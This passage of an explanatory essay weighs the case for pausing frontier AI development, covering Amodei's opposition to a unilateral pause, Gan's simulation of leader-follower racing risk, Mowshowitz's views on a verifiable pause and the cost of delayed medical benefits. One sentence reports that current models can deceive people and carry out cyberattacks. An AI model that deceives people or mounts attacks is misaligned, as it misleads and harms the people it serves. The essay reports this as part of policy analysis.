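Amodei wants to slow AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument after the Future of Life Institute proposed its ban. According to Roussel and colleagues, the think tank pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion in investments and a plan to reach superintelligence.

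Gan's simulation supports a strong objection to one country stopping alone. In it, a leader with a six-month advantage can halt for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Slowing down can also increase the danger. When the leader limits its monthly risk while the follower races, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower catches up just as the technology becomes most dangerous. Requiring researchers to use older models raises the chance from 80 to 87 percent. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the older-models rule, though Gan didn't test a wait of 60 to 90 days.

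The objection is weaker against a pause that both countries can verify. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China. Amodei supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

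A pause might also achieve little. Amodei thought it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, since current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. But researchers could still learn too little during a pause if the most serious dangers appear only in models that it would prevent anyone from building. Gan assumes that safety research continues at a steady rate and that what researchers learn also protects later, more capable models. If that is wrong, a pause would reduce the risk by less than in the simulation.

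A pause also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Gan's payoffs subtract 0.2 for pausing but don't separately count people who would die waiting for a treatment. Someone who expects AI to bring such cures soon and thinks the chance of catastrophe is small could reasonably oppose a pause even if every country complied.
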